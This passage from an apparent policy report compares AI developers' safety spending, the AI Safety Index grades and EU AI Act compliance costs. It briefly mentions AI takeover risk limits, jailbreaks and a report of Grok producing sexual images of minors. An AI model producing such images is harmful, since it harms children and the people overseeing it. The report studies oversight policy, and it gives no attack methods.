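Dean and Larsen propose publishing a sample of projects, picked in proportion to the compute used. This is a weaker deterrent, but it exposes fewer secrets. If 10% of the compute a company classed as non-capability were really capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If only 2% were misclassified, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the project as capability work from its description, and the commercial value of research is not always obvious at first. InstructGPT, for example, began as alignment research and became OpenAI's default model for paying customers.

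A limit on total R&D compute would avoid the classification problem. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends such a hard cap as a first restriction. However, safety research would compete with capability research for less compute. With a cap of 30%, Dean and Larsen's example company could use all 30 units for capability.

Some policy researchers want less compulsion. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want AI companies to publish information about automated AI research voluntarily, and would limit mandatory public disclosure to information related to risk management. They worry that governments could regulate badly or concentrate power in a few companies. But a voluntary system would let each company choose what it counts and when it reports. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September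 2026 provides for independent auditors but, as Gan points out, reserves no compute for safety research. Companies may also lack the records an audit would need. Anthropic, for example, relied on "best-effort" labels for its own 6% figure.

### Spending and safety achieved

A company can meet a spending quota without making its models safer. Bengio and colleagues warned that some safety problems may need leaps of progress, which money can't guarantee. A quota can also penalise improvement. Anthropic reduced the extra compute for its safeguard classifiers from 23.7% to about 1%. If classifiers counted towards a quota, providing the same kind of protection with less compute would have moved the company further from its target.

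The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly once institutions can measure it. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the risk from its work, and the government would set a maximum, for example roughly a 1% chance of an AI takeover per company per month. American aviation rules already limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk limit would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, or for withdrawing a model that misbehaved, even though neither counts as safety research.

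The case for a quota is that auditors can count chip-hours more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a takeover. The AI Futures Project concedes that companies would press assessors for favourable results, and that a government could use subjective risk ratings to punish a company it disliked. A limit on near-term risk might also do little for research that pays off only in the long run, whereas a reserved share of compute would protect it. The group's plan for a safety minimum tries to reduce waste by starting at 5% and raising the figure only if the research produces safety progress without too much capability progress. But someone would still have to judge how much safety progress the research had produced, which is the measurement a quota was supposed to avoid.

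## What the figures imply for developers that do least on safety

A minimum safety share would require the largest changes from the developers that do least on safety. Some of them have small budgets, while others belong to very rich companies. Cheaper safety measures could make a real difference to a developer that is short of money. A rich developer that omits measures it could easily afford must have other reasons, so lower prices may not change what it does.

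### Which developers score worst

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas, each grading the areas they knew best. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them within each area. A company's overall score is the unweighted average of its six area scores.

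| Developer | Score | Grade | Answered the survey | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | yes | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | yes | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | yes | 40 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | yes | 9 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | yes | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | no | 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | no | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | no | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | no | 0 |

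The last column gives the number of publications on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks. A D− starts at 0.7, so xAI failed by 0.05. Its score is closer to Z.ai's than to Mistral's.

The index has 37 indicators, none of which measures spending. Six concern tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders. The nine on current harms include results on safety benchmarks, serious incidents and military use. Four cover plans and research for controlling future AI. The other 18 cover safety frameworks, governance and information sharing, three areas that make up half of the overall score. To do well in these areas, a company mostly has to write, publish and follow policies, which takes staff, lawyers and managers' attention but hardly any compute.

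A low score can mean that a developer does little or that it publishes little. The institute can't verify what companies tell it, and it has almost no information about what they spend on protecting model weights. The five companies that answered its survey have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have given reviewers more to credit. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. Another is endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company might refuse to sign that statement regardless of how good its safeguards are.

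The index also leaves out some capable developers. The institute chose its nine companies partly from an April 2026 leaderboard, and Moonshot, a Chinese developer, is not among them. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model caused panic in Washington that July because it suggested that China might be catching up.

Still, the failing grades reflect more than missing documents. DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse than the others on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run without the company's help. xAI has published a safety framework, but reviewers found nothing in it linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

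The six lowest-scoring developers differ widely in wealth. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, Alibaba Cloud belongs to one of China's largest internet companies, and xAI is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX group. Z.ai disclosed spending $216 million on R&D compute, about 4% of OpenAI's 2024 figure. Mistral, a French company, is also far smaller than the American leaders. DeepSeek appeared to have little money until 2026, when investors gave it billions of dollars.

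### Why a leader's percentage does not transfer

Some safety costs are much the same for every developer. Writing a safety framework, building a set of tests for dangerous capabilities and employing a minimum team all cost about as much for a small company as for a large one. Other costs grow with the business, such as running safeguard classifiers on customers' requests. If F is the fixed cost per year, B is the developer's yearly budget and v is the proportion of the budget that the growing costs take, then

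safety share = F/B + v

Suppose F is $20 million and v is 2%. Both values are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Budget (B) | Fixed part (F/B) | Proportional part (v) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion (OpenAI's R&D compute, 2024) | 0.4% | 2% | 2.4% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| $216 million (Z.ai's R&D compute) | 9.3% | 2% | 11.3% |
| $141 million (MiniMax's R&D compute) | 14.2% | 2% | 16.2% |
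| $100 million | 20% | 2% | 22% |

The same programme takes nine times as large a share of a $100 million budget as of a $5 billion one. If the small company spent 2.4% of its budget, as the large one does, it would spend $2.4 million. Proportional costs would take $2 million, leaving $400,000 towards fixed costs of $20 million. A regulator that saw both companies spending 2.4% might conclude that they took equal care, although the small one could not have paid for most of the programme.

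The fixed and proportional parts are equal when B = F/v, which is $1 billion here. The fixed part is the larger of the two below that value and the smaller above it.

The same problem appears in real companies' staff numbers. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its safety team has "10+" technical staff, or at least one person for every $22 million of its $216 million in R&D compute. OpenAI had about 200 safety staff by Zico Kolter's count, and it paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under research and development in 2025, or one person for every $53 million. Z.ai thus seems to employ more safety staff for its size than OpenAI does. The figures come from different years, and Kolter's count includes policy writers and investigators while Z.ai's covers only technical staff, so Z.ai's number would be higher on OpenAI's definition. Even so, a team of ten or so can't do what 200 people do. Z.ai's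 team works on immediate product safety, such as classifiers and preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and the index lists no papers by the company on extreme risks.

Developers differ even more in compute. According to Transformer, OpenAI planned to run its automated research "intern" with about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total. A safety programme that takes a small share of OpenAI's compute could therefore require more than DeepSeek's entire supply.

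The formula probably overstates the burden on a follower in one respect, because a developer that can copy has a lower F. It can read the leaders' frameworks, download interpretability tools and use published filtering methods without repeating the research. If copying halved F, the share for the $100 million company would drop from 22% to 12%.

But followers can also copy capabilities. Senior US officials accuse Moonshot and other Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. If distillation lets a developer build a strong model for much less than the leader spent, the developer's budget is a poor guide to how dangerous the model could be. The safety work a model needs depends on what it can do, so the share of its budget that the developer needs to spend on safety may be many times the leader's.

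### What compliance with the EU's rules might cost

Real values for F are scarce. Estimates of the cost of complying with the European Union's AI Act come closest, because they price a defined list of tasks for models of different sizes. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a strict European Parliament draft, which required developers to test their models, involve independent experts, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. The Future Society, a nonprofit that favoured strict rules, based its estimates on public data, interviews with experts and compliance costs in industries such as cars and medical devices.

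For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it arrived at three costs:

- €362,500 for internal evaluations, which pays five people for three months at San Francisco salaries
- €101,162 for outside evaluations
- €360,000 for documentation and quality management

Larger models take longer to test. The Future Society assumed that internal evaluations take a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute, while documentation costs stay the same.

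| Training operations | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Between the smallest and the largest model, investment rises 33-fold, but the compliance cost rises only 72%. A straight line through those two rows gives a fixed cost F of about €0.8 million per model and a variable cost v of about 0.03% of investment. Compliance is therefore almost entirely a fixed cost. Fixed costs weigh most on small developers, but this one is small.

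The percentages depend on a high estimate of the investment. The Future Society assumed that a developer buys all its chips and charged their full price to a single model, although the developer could reuse them for the next one. It reasoned that capital is the real bottleneck, since cloud companies often lacked large enough clusters to rent out. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations would cost a developer that can rent chips $12 million to $56 million. The compliance cost of €0.98 million, or about $1.06 million, would be 2% to 9% of that instead of 0.42%, before counting staff.

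The study also assumes staff costs of €41 million for every developer, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. A small developer that does little on safety would spend much less, so compliance would be a larger share of its investment. With staff costs of €5 million, the investment in a model trained with 10^24 operations falls to about €24 million and the compliance share rises to 3.4%.

The study counts only the law's additional cost for companies that already have red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. A developer without a red team would first have to build one, so its F would be well above €0.8 million. For laggards, this is the study's most important omission. Some of its other assumptions are too pessimistic, which partly offsets the omission. For example, it uses San Francisco salaries, which are two to three times European ones.

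The final law differs from the draft. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce risks, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and misuse. The study did not price protection against theft, and protecting against theft by a government could cost more than everything it did price. Other general-purpose models face lighter duties, such as technical documentation and a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so a developer that stays well below that threshold avoids most of the cost.

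Accounting for these objections could easily triple the estimate. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the tripled figure would still be about 1.3% of the investment, so the claim that compliance costs are negligible holds for large developers but is much weaker for small ones.

### DeepSeek's budget before and after 2026

DeepSeek shows how quickly a developer can move from one group to the other. Its best-known cost figure is the $5.6 million it said it spent training its V3 model. *Liang Wenfeng Develops Low-Cost AI Models that Outperform US Giants* compares this with Dario Amodei's estimate of $100 million to $1 billion for Anthropic's models. The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not experiments, staff or earlier models. Final runs made up 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. At those rates, if V3 had been DeepSeek's only model, its R&D compute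 would have cost $25 million to $46 million, and the assumed safety programme would have cost 46% to 83% of that. DeepSeek released other models too, so its actual budget was larger, but a $20 million programme would still have taken a large share of it.

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that it raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation of more than $50 billion, and that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about $3 billion himself. Another round brought in nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The first $7.4 billion alone, spread over three years, would give DeepSeek about $2.5 billion a year, and the assumed programme would use 2.8% of that.

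DeepSeek remains poorly funded by American standards, even after raising $7.4 billion. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* notes that Anthropic had raised $65 billion and OpenAI $122 billion in the previous few months. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, thinks the company could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

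Chips limit DeepSeek more than money does. Liang reportedly told investors that he needed 200,000 of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, but that Huawei could give him only 16,000. Those chips are only part of DeepSeek's supply. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang also said that the company could "acquire some noncompliant chips". All these remarks come from a leaked document. The Low Down, which published parts of it, described it only as a purported transcript, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond when asked about it, according to Fortune (2026).

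The number of safety staff at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral is not publicly known. DeepSeek and Mistral did not reply to the institute's survey, which included a question about the number of technical safety staff. Z.ai's "10+" is therefore the only staff figure from a small laggard, and it allows a rough check on F. Ten people would cost $5 million to $10 million a year at the American rates assumed earlier for safety staff, and probably less in China.

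| Possible value of F | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society's estimate | about €0.8 million per model | evaluations and paperwork, on top of an existing safety team |
| Ten staff at American rates | $5 million to $10 million a year | a small product-safety team |
| Assumed in the formula | $20 million a year | a broader programme |

For a developer with a budget of $100 million, these costs range from about 1% to 20% of the budget. Whether a small developer that lags on safety can afford safety work depends mostly on how much is counted as safety work.

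### Do low shares prove that cost is no obstacle?

The Future Society concluded from its estimate that lawmakers could impose stricter rules "with great confidence that this would not hinder innovation". The leaders' figures seem to support a broader argument, that other developers have no excuse for doing less when the most careful companies use so little compute on safety. InstructGPT's human-feedback training took under 2% of pretraining compute, Anthropic's safety work took 6% of its research compute in one week, and Anthropic's newest classifiers add about 1% to serving compute.

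But these figures reflect what companies chose to do, and adequate safety may require much more. On the index, Anthropic gets a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety, the area that covers control of future AI. One reviewer judged its plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". A lagging developer that matched Anthropic's 6% and got the same results would still have a level of safety that the index's panel considers far too low. A low share can also mean that managers refused requests for more resources, as former insiders say OpenAI did with its Superalignment team.

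The figures also omit delay, which can account for almost the entire cost. The Future Society assumed that an outside evaluation takes three months for a model of 10^26 operations and that 90% of such models fail the first time and need a second evaluation. The expected time is therefore 3 × 1.9 = 5.7 months. The study's cost estimate includes the evaluators' fees and the staff who help them, but not this wait. In the earlier invented example, a new model earned an extra $300 million a week for 26 weeks until a rival overtook it. A delay of 5.7 months would eliminate nearly all of that, about $7.4 billion, compared with a compliance cost of €1.4 million. This is close to a worst case, because developers can avoid much of the delay by letting evaluators test earlier versions while training continues.

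Skilled staff are scarce too. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 604 people in technical AI safety worldwide, including 30 at Google DeepMind. If the five lowest-scoring developers each wanted a team of 30, they would need 150 people, about a quarter of the field. One of them could hire a team at today's salaries, but if all five tried, they would have to train newcomers or outbid the leading developers. Hiring researchers away from the leaders would also weaken the leaders' own safety work.

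Several useful safety measures now cost a small share of a frontier training budget, so a large developer can't plausibly cite cost as its reason for omitting them.

### Can laggards afford safety?

The opposite argument is that the developers that do least on safety would do more if they could. Fixed costs take a large part of a small budget, chips are scarce in China, and a small company that spends a fifth of its money on safety may go out of business.

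The index gives some reasons to doubt that budget alone explains poor safety performance. Z.ai scored higher than xAI and about the same as Alibaba Cloud, a division of a much larger company. Meta, which could pay for any measure discussed so far, got a D+.

Wealth doesn't explain the recent changes in Meta's and xAI's rankings either. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI fell partly because the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and reviewers criticised the company over reports that Grok had produced sexual images of minors. But xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition, and its AI safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

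Many of the missing measures cost very little, so lack of money is unlikely to be why a developer skips them. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no safety framework of their own, though they could adapt one from a competitor's website. The survey has 35 questions, which a few employees could answer in about a week.

On the other hand, no developer with a small budget scores above a D−, and the three highest-scoring companies are all well funded. The scores are consistent with money being necessary but not sufficient for a good grade, though nine companies are too few to separate the effect of wealth from other differences between companies such as Anthropic and Mistral.

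Other explanations concern what companies believe and what the law requires. Reviewers found that Mistral's leaders often play down the risks of frontier AI, and that Z.ai and other Chinese developers largely leave those risks to the government. Fortune (2025) reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blamed the previous edition's poor grades on a lack of regulation. Mistral's result counts against his explanation, because the company is based in the European Union and came last, but the Act had had little time to work. Insurance Journal gave companies' deadline for complying with it as 2 August 2026, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

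Promises are also a weak guide. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Mistral said it would follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and that Meta declined. Yet Meta's score is four times Mistral's.

### Which savings would help which laggards

Returning to the formula, suppose that new methods halve either the fixed cost or the proportional one.

| Safety share | $100 million budget | $5 billion budget |
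|---|---|---|
| F = $20 million, v = 2% | 22% | 2.4% |
| Fixed cost halved | 12% | 2.2% |
| Proportional cost halved | 21% | 1.4% |

Small developers gain most from anything that lowers fixed costs, such as shared test suites, model safety frameworks and free tools, which one organisation pays for and many use. EU officials expect that developers who follow the code of practice may have lower administrative costs. Public testing institutes could save small developers more by testing their models, because the developers would then need fewer evaluators of their own. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no financial ties to the American and British government institutes that test its models, apart from giving them free access to the models for the work.

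For a developer that is short of chips, the main constraint on a safety measure is how much compute it takes. DeepSeek can now hire a safety team, but it can't easily replace the chips it gives to safety research. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data suits such a developer well because it takes little compute. According to Yicai Global, China's most advanced models have tens of billions of active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. For a model with 50 billion, the filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested would take about 0.1% of the operations needed for training. Export controls slow the development of dangerous capabilities in China by making chips scarcer, but they also make it harder for developers there to spare chips for safety research.

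Filtering has another advantage for DeepSeek, which has promised investors that it will keep developing open-source technology, according to Mint. Anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's safeguard classifiers, so classifiers that use less compute, like Anthropic's, don't protect against a user who has downloaded the weights. Among laggards, they help only those that serve models themselves, as DeepSeek does in its app. Open weights do help with testing, because outsiders can evaluate the model on their own chips at no cost to the developer.

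Among the developers that do least on safety, the richest would save the most money from lower proportional costs, such as those of classifiers. Halving v would save the $5 billion company $50 million a year, or 1% of its budget. But a company that could already afford the measure and left it out probably won't adopt it for a saving that small. Delay is a more serious problem for such a company, though less so if its rivals have to wait too. Better engineering at one company can't make its rivals wait, but a legal requirement can if it covers all of them.

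The Frontier Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, would put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. As Transformer describes it, every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Larger ones would also need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit, and the very largest would have to hire a licensed outside verifier. Tiers like these spare small companies most of the fixed costs, but if they depend on a company's size rather than on what its models can do, they would also spare a small company with a very capable model. For risks where the least careful developer determines everyone's danger, that exemption could undo much of the rules' benefit. Rich developers that do little on safety may resist even the cheaper duties. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has challenged a California law in a lawsuit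 that Transformer says could end all AI transparency laws.

Bringing a lagging developer up to standard could also make the leaders more careful. OpenAI's safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic now commits to delaying development only while it believes it has a significant lead. Under rules like these, one careless developer near the frontier gives the others a reason to relax their safeguards, so helping or forcing it to improve can do much more good than its market share suggests.
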